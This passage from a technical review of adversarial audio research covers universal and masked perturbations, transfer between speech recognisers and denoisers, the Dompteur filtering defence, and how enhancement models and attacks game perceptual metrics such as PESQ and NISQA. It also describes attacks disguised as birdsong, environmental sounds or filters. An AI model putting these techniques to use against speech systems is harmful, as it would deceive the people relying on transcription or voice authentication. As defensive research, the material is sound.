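Schwarzer and colleagues calculated how loud a universal perturbation could be while staying masked in every recording it had to work on. For each frequency and moment, they took the lowest masking threshold among the recordings. If five clips have thresholds of 62, 55, 48, 40 and 12 dB at some point, the perturbation can reach only 12 dB there, even though the other four clips could hide much more. With more clips, it is more likely that at least one speaker is pausing at any moment, so the limit falls towards the level that background noise alone can mask.

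Every clip in the experiment used the same background noise and room, which favoured the attacker. Even so, universal perturbations that had to stay imperceptible only slightly reduced the quality of the denoisers' output.

Hussain and colleagues and Vadillo and Santana did build effective universal perturbations, but they allowed more noise.

### Transfer, processing and a lower standard

An attacker who can't inspect the target has to rely on transfer, which is also difficult with a well-hidden perturbation. Schwarzer and colleagues tried masked attacks built for one denoiser on three others, which still worked almost as well as usual. They then raised the limit back to the full masking threshold and optimised δ on two versions of Demucs at once, but the attack still caused only minor damage to a third version. They say that earlier, audible attacks did transfer between denoisers.

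Zhang and colleagues achieved transfer by accepting lower sound quality. They optimised δ against several speech models at once to distort representations that other systems were likely to share. On one English dataset, the word error rates of seven recognisers not used to build the attack rose from about 2–4% to between 20% and 64%. The L∞ bound was about 1,030 steps on the 16-bit scale, more than ten times the bound of 100 in the earlier examples. The average SNR for each English dataset was 16 to 18 dB.

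Twenty people compared four altered sentences with the originals and gave the sound quality an average score of 3.01 out of 5. Two earlier attacks scored 2.67 and 2.63. The listeners rated the clarity of the words much higher, at 4.32, so they mostly objected to the noise.

Zhang and colleagues say they want the audio to remain usable rather than the perturbation to be imperceptible. They compare the noise to that of a typical café or street. Usable audio can be enough if the attacker has a legitimate reason to alter the recording, such as protecting a voice from cloning software, or if the recipient can't ask for another recording.

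They cite earlier work in which scores above 3 mean the noise is acceptable. Their result only just meets that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.73 to 3.29. They report no score for untouched recordings, so it's unclear how much the attack reduced quality.

The strong perturbation survives a good deal of processing. The next table shows word error rates on English sentences for VibeVoice-ASR, one of the seven recognisers. The middle column gives the rates for recordings with random noise at an SNR of about 15 dB instead of the attack.

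| Processing before transcription | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 103.9% |
| Storing each sample with fewer bits | 3.0% | 73.4% |
| Lowering the sample rate and raising it again | 5.3% | 55.8% |
| Rebuilding the sound from a mel spectrogram | 6.6% | 59.0% |
| Demucs denoiser | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| DeepFilterNet3 denoiser | 1.1% | 37.8% |
| AudioPure | 8.7% | 21.6% |
| Changing the speed | 57.5% | 89.9% |

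AudioPure, which adds noise and then uses a generative model to remove it along with the perturbation, worked best. Changing the speed was hardly a defence, because the change itself caused most of the errors.

Several of these steps come from *WaveGuard*, which uses them to detect attacks by checking whether the transcript changes. If the transcript is still wrong after processing but wrong in a different way, *WaveGuard* can still detect the attack. Many transcripts changed after the mel spectrogram step, since the word error rate fell from 103.9% to 59.0%, but word error rates alone aren't enough to determine how often *WaveGuard* would have detected the attack.

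### How much effect a quieter attack loses

Turning a perturbation down weakens it, but not at a constant rate. Zhang and colleagues scaled down finished perturbations and measured HuBERT's word error rate. It was 193% at full amplitude, 158% at three quarters of the amplitude (2.5 dB quieter), and 59% at half the amplitude (6 dB quieter). An attacker who wanted a quieter attack would optimise δ again for the lower level, and would probably lose less of the attack's effect than these figures show.

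When Zhang and colleagues weakened the penalty on masking violations beyond the value they had chosen, the attack became no more effective on the three models they checked, but its SNR kept falling. An attacker who ignores sound quality may therefore add noise that doesn't help the attack. This penalty and the one on total energy still limited the noise, since removing both lowered the SNR to 8.5 dB.

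Schwarzer and colleagues optimised the perturbation separately for limits 8, 12 and 16 dB below the masking threshold, which allow about 40%, 25% and 16% of the threshold amplitude. They used the strictest limit in their listening test. On average across four denoisers and a range of recordings, the attack did less damage at stricter limits but remained effective at all three.

The limit mattered most in recordings with little background noise and no reverberation, where the speech was almost the only thing that could hide the perturbation. In noisier or more reverberant recordings, even the strictest limit still allowed a strong attack.

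A test on a single clip gives a rough idea of how much a quieter perturbation weakens an attack on a denoiser. STOI fell by about 1.4 between the denoiser's input and its output when the limit was the full masking threshold, and by about 1.1 when the limit was 12 dB lower and temporal masking was added. The stricter attack used far less amplitude and still left the speech unintelligible. A targeted attack would probably tolerate the same reduction less well, because it fails if a few words of the transcript are wrong, whereas a denoiser's output can be slightly less degraded and still be useless.

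Tightening the limit had a smaller effect in simulated rooms, mainly because loosening it did not make those attacks much stronger. Schwarzer and colleagues aren't sure why. Their algorithm may have a weakness, or reflections may smooth out a perturbation's fine detail however loud it is.

The researchers could hear crackling in recordings attacked under the loosest of the three limits. Most of the formulas they used to estimate sound quality still showed no significant difference between the limits. They take this to mean that even the loosest limit does very little damage, but the formulas seem to have missed the crackling.

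### A recogniser that ignores what people can't hear

*Dompteur* accepts that attacks will succeed and tries to make them audible, whereas most defences try to stop them. If a recogniser receives only sounds that people can hear, a perturbation must be audible to affect it.

Researchers modified Kaldi in 2021 by adding two filters. One removes the parts of the spectrogram below the masking threshold plus a margin Φ. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB and Φ is 12 dB, the filter removes anything below 52 dB at that frequency. The other removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which contribute little to speech. They then retrained the recogniser on filtered speech so that it could recognise speech without the missing detail.

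To test the two filters, the researchers gave the attacker complete knowledge of the system. Schönherr and colleagues' masked attack failed every time because it put the perturbation exactly where a filter removes it. The researchers therefore built an adaptive attack, which accounts for both filters when it calculates how to change the recording. They ran it on 50 sentences with four step sizes and kept the least noisy successful result for each sentence.

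They measured noise with the segmental SNR, which is the average of the SNRs, in decibels, of each 16 ms of audio, so a pause counts as much as speech of the same length. The earlier example of four seconds of speech and a one-second pause has an overall SNR of 25 dB but a segmental SNR of only about 17 dB.

| System and attack | Successful attacks | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
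| Ordinary Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 3 dB | 50 of 50 | 0.9 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Filtered, Φ = 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

The headline result is that the defence forces attackers to add 24.33 dB of noise on average. This is the difference between the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi and the adaptive attack at Φ = 12 dB, where only 2 of the 50 attempts succeeded, too few to estimate reliably how much noise is typically necessary. The increase of about 13 dB at Φ = 6 dB is much better supported, because 46 attacks succeeded at that setting.

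Removing only sounds below the masking model's threshold of hearing had a modest effect. At a margin of Φ = 0, the adaptive attack was about 5 dB noisier than the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi and only 2 dB noisier than the unmasked one. Most of the benefit came from larger margins, at which the filter also removes sounds that people should be able to hear. At Φ = 12 dB, it removes sounds up to four times the threshold amplitude.

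The adaptive attack also did nothing to hide the remaining noise. An attacker who tried to keep that noise as close to the threshold as possible might need less of it, so the table doesn't establish a minimum.

Hiding commands in other sounds didn't get around the defence. At Φ = 12 dB, only 5 of 50 attacks on birdsong and 3 of 50 on music succeeded, with noise 24 dB and 21 dB louder than in the unmasked attacks on ordinary Kaldi. But at Φ = 0, the attacks on music were 3 dB quieter than on the unmodified system.

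Narrowing the frequency range further barely increased the noise. With the masking filter switched off, the average segmental SNR stayed between 7.3 and 8.5 dB across six narrower ranges, because the attacker moved the perturbation into the remaining frequencies. Fewer attacks succeeded when the range ended at 3,000 Hz, but normal recognition also got worse.

#### Listening tests and the cost to ordinary speech

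The researchers recruited 355 people online for a MUSHRA test with two sets each of speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained the original, a noisy anchor, a masked attack on ordinary Kaldi and attacks on the filtered system at Φ = 0, 6 and 12 dB. Which version people heard explained about 77% of the variation in their ratings. The researchers conclude that attacks on the filtered system are easy to tell from the originals and from the attacks on ordinary Kaldi.

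That conclusion is plausible given the negative SNRs, but the 77% isn't strong evidence for it. The six versions included an untouched recording and one the researchers deliberately made noisier than any attack. These two would have produced a large effect even if all four attacks had sounded the same.

For ordinary speech, the word error rate rose from 5.90% with unmodified Kaldi to 6.10% at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14 dB, so the strongest filter caused about a third more errors. The researchers recommend a margin of at least 12 dB to protect against an attacker with full knowledge, and think a smaller margin might be enough against attacks played over the air. They measured these error rates on clear recordings of people reading newspaper sentences. The increase might be larger for noisy recordings, since a quiet consonant can already be close to the threshold.

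The frequency filter cost nothing by itself. The best result with that filter alone was 5.55%, slightly better than the unmodified system.

#### Filtering without retraining

Lossy compression removes much of the same detail, and several earlier defences compress or otherwise simplify a recording before transcribing it. *Dompteur* argues that this destroys perturbations made without the defence in mind, but doesn't change what the recogniser responds to. An attacker who expects the defence can look for a perturbation that survives it.

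Skipping the retraining also makes ordinary transcription worse. When unmodified Kaldi transcribed speech that had passed through the masking filter, its word error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%, which is higher than the retrained system's rate at its strictest setting. The rise also supports the idea that recognisers use detail people can't hear, because the filter mainly removed sounds that the masking model treats as inaudible. The retrained system relied little on that detail, with an error rate of 6.10% on filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech.

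Some processing can force an attacker to make a perturbation louder even without retraining, as Hussain and colleagues' mel spectrogram step did. That step and the filter in *Dompteur* both discard information that matters little to human hearing. Rounding samples to fewer bits is not based on hearing, so there is less reason to expect surviving perturbations to be audible.

Adding random noise is simpler still, but it lowers sound quality. Schwarzer and colleagues found that noise partly protected denoisers, but only at levels that also made them work worse on ordinary recordings. They did not test an attacker who knew about the noise and prepared for it.

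More recent work retrains the speech tokeniser instead. Zhang and colleagues trained a tokeniser on noisy speech while keeping its representations close to those of clean speech, then trained it further on examples of their own attack. A small language model that used it scored 92.7 out of 100 at understanding spoken commands in clean recordings and 77.9 under attack. With an earlier tokeniser designed to resist noise, the score fell from 96.7 to 35.0. But they tested the new tokeniser against the same kind of attack they had trained it on. An attack designed specifically against it might still succeed, and the published tests don't show how much noise that would take.

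## How well perceptual metrics predict listeners

Listening tests are too slow and expensive to run at every step of an attack, so many researchers use a perceptual metric, a formula or trained model that predicts how listeners would rate a sound. These metrics tend to work best on the kind of sound their developers had in mind, such as audio from a bad phone line. Their predictions can become worthless when an algorithm optimises a recording to score well.

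| Metric | Developed to assess | Needs the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Segmental SNR | Speech coding | Yes |
| PESQ | Telephone networks and codecs | Yes |
| POLQA | Newer phone and internet networks | Yes |
| STOI | Intelligibility of processed noisy speech | Yes |
| ViSQOL | Speech in internet calls | Yes |
| PEMO-Q | Compressed speech and music | Yes |
| Fréchet Audio Distance | Music enhancement | No, but it needs a set of recordings for comparison |
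| CDPAM | Small differences between speech recordings | Yes |
| NISQA | Phone and internet calls | No |
| DNSMOS | Noise suppression | No |

A metric that compares a perturbed recording with the original measures how much it has changed, so it is relevant to whether the perturbation is imperceptible. Without the original, a metric can only estimate how good the recording sounds, which is closer to a measure of naturalness.

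### Metrics that compare recordings

*Dompteur* reports segmental SNR, which accounts for pauses better than ordinary SNR but still weights energy at all frequencies equally and ignores masking.

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) adds a model of hearing. According to *The PESQetarian* (De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024), the software matches the recording and its original in level and timing, then passes both through this model. It adds up the differences over frequency and time and turns the total into a predicted mean opinion score, up to about 4.5. The International Telecommunication Union made PESQ a standard in 2001 and later replaced it with POLQA (Perceptual Objective Listening Quality Analysis), which also compares the recording with its original. PESQ is still the usual choice in research on speech enhancement.

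Schwarzer and colleagues used STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) in their attacks on denoisers. STOI divides the original and attacked recordings into frequency bands, tracks how the level of each band rises and falls over about 0.4 seconds, and calculates how closely the two patterns match. It skips frames in which the original is nearly silent, so hiss in the pauses, often the most audible part of a norm-bounded attack, barely affects the score.

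ViSQOL compares small patches of the two spectrograms with a similarity formula adapted from image processing. PEMO-Q simulates several stages of hearing, from filtering in the inner ear to the way the auditory system adapts to a continuing sound, and correlates the two simulated responses. CDPAM is a neural network that outputs a distance between two recordings, trained partly on people's judgements of which recordings sounded the same or more alike.

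Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) compares collections of sounds. A neural network turns each short stretch of audio into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The software calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ (the spread) of the embeddings in each collection, a and b, and then

$$\text{FAD} = \|\mu_a-\mu_b\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_a+\Sigma_b-2(\Sigma_a\Sigma_b)^{1/2}\right)$$

If the embeddings were single numbers, with means of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the distance would be (5 − 2)² + (3 − 1)² = 13. The formula does not account for the order of the stretches, and the result depends heavily on the network. A network trained to recognise instruments may give almost the same embedding for audio with and without faint hiss.

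### Metrics that rate a single recording

*NISQA* (Mittag, Naderi and colleagues, 2021) estimates the quality of a call without a clean copy for comparison. It divides a mel spectrogram into overlapping 150 ms segments, and a neural network extracts features from each. Further layers relate the segments to one another and weight them, because a few bad moments can spoil a call. NISQA outputs an overall score and scores for noisiness, coloration, discontinuity and loudness. Mittag and colleagues trained it on about 73,000 files rated by listeners, mostly with distortions found in communication networks.

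DNSMOS is also a neural network trained on listener ratings, but those ratings are of audio processed by noise suppressors. One version separately scores the speech, the background noise and the overall sound.

NISQA's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 with listeners' ratings on four sets of calls that Mittag and colleagues had kept out of training. A Pearson correlation is 1 or −1 when two sets of numbers, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

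The result was very different for speech codecs, which compress speech for transmission. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025) compared six metrics with listeners' scores for 40 clips at six codec settings. The correlation was 0.18 for NISQA and 0.21 for DNSMOS's speech score. It was higher for three metrics that use the original recording, at 0.72 for POLQA, 0.69 for PESQ and 0.55 for ViSQOL. ViSQOL's correlation was 0.69 on conventional codecs but only 0.30 on neural ones, which can rebuild a sentence so that it sounds right without closely matching the original.

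NISQA's drop comes partly from a difference in method. Mittag and colleagues averaged over several files with the same distortion, which smooths out errors, while Lechler and colleagues compared file by file. The type of sound also matters, and neither study included adversarial perturbations.

### Noise, background sounds and altered voices

Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, tested metrics on the kinds of change that different attacks make. They used 30 speech recordings to make 30 clips with random noise, 30 with environmental sounds such as wind, engines, animals or music, and 30 with altered pitch or speed. Thirty students rated how similar each clip was to its original on a scale from 1 to 7.

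The table gives the Pearson correlation between each measure and the ratings. The norms should have negative correlations, because a larger change should sound less like the original.

| Measure | Noise | Environmental sound | Altered pitch or speed | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.25 | 0.23 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| L2 norm | −0.77 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| L∞ norm | −0.67 | −0.54 | 0.07 | −0.41 |
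| NISQA | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Score fitted to this kind of data | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The L2 norm did well on noise because the clips differed mainly in how much noise they contained, and hardly at all in its frequency or timing. The norm's rank correlation (Spearman's) was even stronger, at −0.93. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so a curved relationship doesn't reduce it. A curve is likely here because doubling the norm adds 6 dB whether it goes from 100 to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000, although the second increase in the norm is ten times as large.

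SNR should have benefited in the same way, and it's unclear why it didn't. Duan and colleagues' chart shows average ratings for the noisy clips rising steadily with SNR. Ratings of individual clips may vary a lot around those averages, and with only 30 clips, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6.

The norms' poor results on altered pitch and speed are easier to explain. If someone speeds up a 100 Hz tone by 1%, the new version is 5 ms, or half a cycle, ahead after half a second. Its peaks then line up with the original's troughs, so the difference between them has twice the tone's amplitude. The SNR at that moment is −6 dB, although few people would notice such a small change of speed in ordinary speech. Schwarzer and colleagues similarly point out that delaying a recording by a few milliseconds can make the squared error very large.

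NISQA's overall correlation is lower than its correlation for any single type. This can happen when a metric ranks clips reasonably within each type but scores one type too high or too low relative to another. NISQA doesn't receive the original, so it can give a high score to a clean voice at the wrong pitch, which listeners would rate as very different from the original. Duan and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that NISQA's training data contained noise and environmental sounds but not altered voices.

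The score of 0.93 in the last row came from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, which Duan and colleagues fitted to their own speech samples. It shows that a metric tailored to a set of sounds can closely match listeners' judgements. But a random forest can almost memorise a set of 90 clips, so the score would mean much less if the training data included any of the test clips.

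The rating scale defined low similarity as the speakers sounding very different, so a listener could give a high rating to a clip with obvious traffic noise if the voice was unchanged. The results therefore don't show which clips listeners would have found natural or been unable to tell from the original.

### A larger test with music

*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* used 200 volunteers and 18,000 pairs of ten-second music clips. Each pair contained an original and a version altered in one of six ways. Three of the alterations added noise, which was limited by an L2 norm, limited by an L∞ norm, or confined to one Bark band. The other three shifted the pitch by up to five semitones, changed the speed by up to 20%, or compressed the dynamic range, which reduces the difference between loud and quiet passages.

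The study's "adversarial perturbations" were generic noise and effects, not optimised to fool a model. A five-semitone pitch shift is also obvious to almost anyone.

No existing metric followed the listeners closely. Rank correlations with the raw similarity ratings ran from 0.18 for SNR to 0.35 for FAD with embeddings from MERT, a neural network trained on music. They were somewhat higher for the forced choices between two altered versions:

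| Metric | Rank correlation with forced choices |
|---|---|
| CDPAM | 0.22 |
| SNR | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q | 0.31 |
| FAD with VGGish, a general audio network | 0.33 |
| FAD with MERT | 0.44 |
| The study's own model | 0.65 |

CDPAM may have done badly partly because it is a speech metric. But even a metric that measured similarity perfectly would not have reached a correlation of 1 with the forced-choice scores. A version's score was the number of times listeners chose it over the other five versions of the same track, so it depended on how those versions sounded. A version with the same faint hiss could be chosen in all five comparisons for one track and only two for another, where the other versions had fainter changes.

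The study's own model passes MERT's embeddings through a smaller network. Training moved the embeddings of an original and its altered version closer together and pushed those of different recordings apart. The network also received the settings of each change, such as the number of semitones. A version of the network trained on the same changes without those settings reached 0.55.

A correlation of 0.65 is a clear improvement, but the test used the same six kinds of change as the training. If the model also needs the settings when it compares two recordings, it could not assess an unknown attack in the same way, because the settings would be unknown too. The result also doesn't show how the model would rate a perturbation optimised against a speech recogniser, or against the model itself.

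### How SNR can fall while predicted quality rises

Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, attacked DeepSpeech on 100 recordings, with and without a perceptual penalty. The target was always "open the door", and both versions succeeded every time.

| Attack | SNR | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| No perceptual penalty | 27.9 dB | 3.3 |
| With perceptual penalty | 24.1 dB | 4.0 |

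The second attack added about 2.4 times as much energy but had the better predicted quality. Its penalty multiplies the perturbation's energy in each frequency bin by a weight that depends on the masking threshold t, in decibels:

$$w = 10^{-0.06\,t}$$

A bin with a threshold of 20 dB is weighted about 250 times as heavily as one with a threshold of 60 dB. The optimiser can therefore reduce the penalty by moving energy from the first bin to the second, even if keeping the attack working means adding much more energy there than it removed.

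Szurley and Kolter explain the higher SNR without the penalty by saying that the perturbation can spread over the whole spectrum, which lowers the level at each frequency. But spreading energy doesn't reduce its total. More likely, an attack without the penalty needs less energy because it can use whichever frequencies influence the recogniser most.

When Szurley and Kolter increased the penalty further, PESQ came close to its maximum, and they concluded that a listener would hear no difference. They presented PESQ as a substitute for listening tests and did not check this conclusion with listeners. PESQ probably ranks the attacks correctly by how good they sound, since Qin and colleagues' listeners also preferred masked attacks. It is weaker evidence that the quieter attack was inaudible. Szurley and Kolter normalised each frame to a similar level, so the masking model treats a pause as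 if it were loud, and their spectrogram shows much of the remaining perturbation at high frequencies when nobody is speaking.

### When the metric becomes the target

Replacing the norm bound with a perceptual metric and optimising the perturbation for high predicted quality may not make the audio sound better, because the optimiser raises the score in whatever way is easiest.

In an early example from speech enhancement, *Learning with Learned Loss Function* (2019) used Quality-Net, a neural network that predicts PESQ scores, to guide an enhancement model. The true PESQ score improved for the first few iterations. It then fell while Quality-Net's prediction kept rising, because the enhancement model was now producing sounds unlike any in Quality-Net's training data.

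#### A formula can fail too

De Oliveira and colleagues trained an enhancement model to maximise PESQ. The model raised the average score from 1.97 for the noisy recordings to 3.82, which would have been among the best published results. But ten audio experts rated its output the worst in the test, below the untreated noisy speech, probably because of high-pitched artefacts.

De Oliveira and colleagues trained a related model to raise PESQ while distorting the signal, and it learned a cruder trick, putting a huge click at the start of each recording. They then changed only the first sample of each original noisy recording, setting it to 666, far above any normal value. The average PESQ score rose to 3.46.

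The click works because PESQ matches the recordings in level before comparing them. It estimates the level from the sum of the squared samples, and a single enormous sample dominates that sum. PESQ then gets the level of everything else wrong and greatly underestimates the noise. The click itself is left out of the comparison because the software multiplies the first sample of the frame by zero when it calculates the spectrogram. A more robust estimate of the level fixed this fault, but not the one behind the high-pitched artefacts.

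#### Trained predictors under attack

Trained predictors can be wrong in either direction. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* describes a perturbation that peaked 36 dB below the speech and lowered DNSMOS's three scores for one recording from about 4 to 1. In the paper's listening test, at most 10 of the 35 participants reported a difference between any pair of clips. One of the two pairs that reached 10 was identical, so the changes were at least hard to hear.

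In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) degraded 30 clean recordings so that they still scored highly on UTMOS, a widely used predictor that works without the original recording. When they attacked the waveform directly, the first step in one run buried the speech in white noise and the score collapsed. Later steps made tiny adjustments to the noise until the UTMOS score was high again, while the PESQ score stayed low. They chose PESQ as the check because another trained predictor might have had similar weaknesses.

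Schwarzer and colleagues tried DNSMOS, NISQA and Whisper's word error rate as objectives for attacking denoisers. The optimiser found attacks that made the denoiser output adversarial noise, which worsened the metric's score without necessarily ruining the speech for listeners.

Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, compared four predictors under the same attack, which altered speech inside a neural codec with access only to the predictor's score. They counted the attack as successful if the score rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one independent measure, such as intelligibility, got worse. It succeeded on 90% of clips for NISQA, 21% for SSL-MOS, 14% for DNSMOS and 6% for UTMOS.

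Despite the 6%, Huang and Toda defeated UTMOS with access to its gradients. A gradient-based attack on SSL-MOS also succeeded on almost every clip, with an L∞ bound of only about 66 steps on the 16-bit scale. Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test, and two other predictors scored the changes made by the weaker attack on SSL-MOS as marginal. Retraining SSL-MOS on successful attacks did not protect it against other kinds of attack and reduced its agreement with listeners on unfamiliar recordings.

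#### Optimising several metrics at once

Using several predictors together doesn't solve the problem. In *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026) took speech from seven enhancement systems and added a signal optimised to raise four predictors' scores at once. For one system, NISQA rose by 1.99 points, DNSMOS by 0.71, UTMOS by 0.49 and SCOREQ by 0.30. Distill-MOS, which they left out of the optimisation, fell by 0.02.

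Eleven listeners then compared optimised and original versions from two of the systems in a MUSHRA test. They rated none of the optimised versions higher on average, and the analysis ruled out changes of more than 4.3 points out of 100. The same listeners rated the two systems 8.5 points apart, so the test could detect a real difference. One score that the optimiser had not tried to raise was better evidence than the four that rose.

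A trained predictor is therefore an unreliable replacement for a norm bound for an attacker, because it may let through noise that the bound would have ruled out. NISQA looks especially unsuitable for attacks that change prosody, since its scores had a correlation of 0.39 with listeners on altered pitch and speed. Yet Duan and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues used it to measure quality in *SMACK*.

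### What SNR or PESQ alone can show

A paper that reports only SNR shows how much energy the attack added relative to the recording. This helps compare two strengths of the same attack on the same clips, but SNR can't show that one kind of attack sounds better than another. Szurley and Kolter's result suggests that it can also rank two versions of one attack in the wrong order.

A high PESQ or POLQA score is better evidence, because both metrics compare the audio with the original using a model of hearing. But the score is still a prediction, the model was designed for communication networks, and an average can hide a few clips with obvious noise. De Oliveira and colleagues recommend using several metrics and confirming the results by listening.

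*Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (2026) points out that an enhancement model trained on PESQ cannot be fairly compared on PESQ with models that were not. The same applies to attacks, so a paper that uses PESQ to shape a perturbation needs another way to judge the sound.

Makarov and colleagues avoid this problem by using a masking model to shape the perturbation and judging the altered input with POLQA, SNR and ESTOI, an extended version of STOI. At one setting, the enhancement system produced the attacker's sentence with a word error rate of 20%, and the altered input had a POLQA score of 3.19 and an SNR of about 13 dB. At a much stricter setting, POLQA rose to 4.59 and SNR to 32 dB, but the word error rate was 117%, so the attack had failed. This attack clearly loses strength as it gets quieter, but without a listening test we can't tell whether anyone would notice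 the perturbation at a POLQA score of 3.19, or how much quieter it would have to be before nobody did.

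## Attacks disguised as background sound or room acoustics

A perturbation can be audible without raising suspicion if listeners have an ordinary explanation for it. Most people who hear birds behind a voice will assume a window is open, and most who hear an echo will assume the room is large. An attacker who relies on this only needs the altered recording to sound natural, so the perturbation can be much stronger than a masking threshold would allow.

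An attacker can add a perturbation that sounds like part of the surroundings, or filter the recording so that it seems to have been made in a different room or with a different microphone.

### Birdsong that changes a command

Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019), in *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers*, start with an example from images. Most drivers would ignore a small insect on a stop sign, but an arbitrary pattern across the whole sign would look strange. For audio, they use birdsong as the equivalent of the insect.

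One attack uses a generative adversarial network, which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces sounds, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real recordings of birds. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator and to produce sounds that make a speech recogniser output the attacker's word when added to a spoken command. The training objective keeps the added sound, δ, close to the bird recordings and doesn't include a norm to keep it small.

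Yakura and colleagues attacked the same model as Alzantot and colleagues, which classifies one-second spoken commands. With the birdsong added, the model classified recordings of "yes" and "no" as "stop". The researchers then played one clip of each word to 25 people, who wrote down what they heard and anything abnormal they noticed. Everyone wrote the original word, and six people mentioned birds, but nobody found the clips suspicious.

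At least six listeners therefore heard the perturbation and accepted it as natural. Others may have heard it without mentioning it. But the test was small, with two clips and one target word. Even if 5% of people would find such clips suspicious, a group of 25 could easily include none of them. Yakura and colleagues also don't report how often the method succeeded, and changing one short command is much easier than inserting a sentence.

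### Recorded sounds as perturbations

Duan and colleagues used recordings of real sounds, such as a brook, hail or a rooster, to make a speaker recognition system mistake one person for another. Their attack adjusts how loud each sound is and, in the final version, its pitch. It doesn't adjust individual audio samples, so it can't produce the finely tuned hiss of a norm-bounded attack.

The attacker has a few seconds of the target speaker's voice but no access to the system. Duan and colleagues used voice conversion software to produce more speech in that voice, trained substitute models on it, and relied on attacks made against the substitutes also working on the target. They measured this transfer by the match rate, the share of altered recordings for which the substitute and the target model give the same wrong answer. The table shows match rates averaged across four target models, as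 a range over the four kinds of substitute.

| Perturbation | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Noise with an L∞ bound | 0.10–0.14 |
| Altered pitch or rhythm of the speech | 0.15–0.22 |
| Environmental sound | 0.23–0.27 |

The environmental sounds may have done better than optimised noise because such noise exploits details of the model it was built on, while different models respond in similar ways to the broader features of a real sound. The study doesn't test this explanation, but greater loudness is probably not the reason. With samples running from −1 to 1, the researchers set an L∞ bound of 0.05 on the noise and the same limit on the weights of the environmental sounds. If that limit applied to the sum of the weights, as it did in their final attack, and no recording peaked above 1, the mixture couldn't peak above 0.05 either.

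All these rates are low. Each target model could identify six speakers, so a random guess would name any given speaker about 17% of the time. The final attack combined several substitute models with pitch-shifted sounds and fooled smart speakers in 53% of 96 attempts. Replacing the environmental sounds with noise lowered the success rate to 29%, and altering the pitch of the speech instead gave 33%.

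### What the transferability-perception ratio hides

Duan and colleagues combine transfer and sound quality in one number, the transferability-perception ratio (TPR):

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{m}{8-q}$$

Here m is the match rate, and q is the similarity to the original that the random forest from the previous section predicts, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). A higher ratio means more transfer for each point of quality lost.

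Suppose one attack has a match rate of 0.24 and a quality of 5, which gives a ratio of 0.24/3 = 0.08. Another has a match rate of 0.48 and a quality of 2, which gives 0.48/6 = 0.08. The first usually fails but sounds fairly close to the original, while the second works about half the time and sounds terrible. The two attacks get the same ratio, even though an attacker would need the first to get past an attentive listener and would prefer the second against an unattended device.

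Improvements in quality also raise the ratio much more near the top of the scale than near the bottom. Going from 6 to 7 doubles the ratio, while going from 1 to 2 increases it by only 17%.

Among individual sounds, the brook had a ratio of 0.29, the alarm 0.25 and a clip labelled "Rock2" 0.16. Hail reached 0.26 when the researchers shifted its pitch, but only 0.05 when they added optimised noise to it. The noise clearly made the combination worse, but we can't tell from the ratio whether it reduced transfer or ruined the sound, because 0.05 is compatible with any match rate from 0.05 to 0.35.

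Some of the published ratios also seem too high. When the attacker had eight seconds of the target's speech, the ratio for environmental sounds was 0.25. The average match rate for these sounds was also about 0.25, so the predicted quality would have to be 7, the maximum. But the predicted quality of the finished attack averaged about 4 to 5, depending on the test. At a quality of 4.5, a match rate of 0.25 gives a ratio of 0.07. The published figure may come from a different set of recordings, or the predictor may have rated the sounds in that experiment too highly.

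### A filter that follows the voice

A filter turns some frequencies up and others down, like the tone controls on a stereo. Ordinary recordings contain similar changes, such as when a speaker turns away from the microphone. *Effective and Inconspicuous Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples with Adaptive Filtering* (O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues, 2021) uses a filter that changes from one short frame to the next, with a separate setting for each of 128 frequency bands.

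If X is the original's spectrum in frame t and H is the filter's gain at frequency f, the output is H times X. The perturbation is the difference between the output and the original:

$$\delta_t(f) = \left(H_t(f)-1\right)X_t(f)$$

The perturbation is therefore proportional to the recording. In the earlier example, speech has a typical amplitude of 2,000 and a pause contains room noise at 10. A gain of 1.5 at every frequency changes the speech by 1,000 and the pause by 5, whereas an L∞ attack with ε = 100 can change both by 100. If the recording contains complete silence, the filter has nothing to amplify. In an example on the filter attack's project page, a masked attack leaves noise at the end of a recording, while the filtered version stays silent.

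In the example, the perturbation is only 6 dB below the original throughout. Added hiss would be obvious at that level. The filter makes everything 3.5 dB louder, which is audible in a direct comparison but doesn't sound like a separate noise. A real attack varies the gain across frequencies, which changes the tone of the voice.

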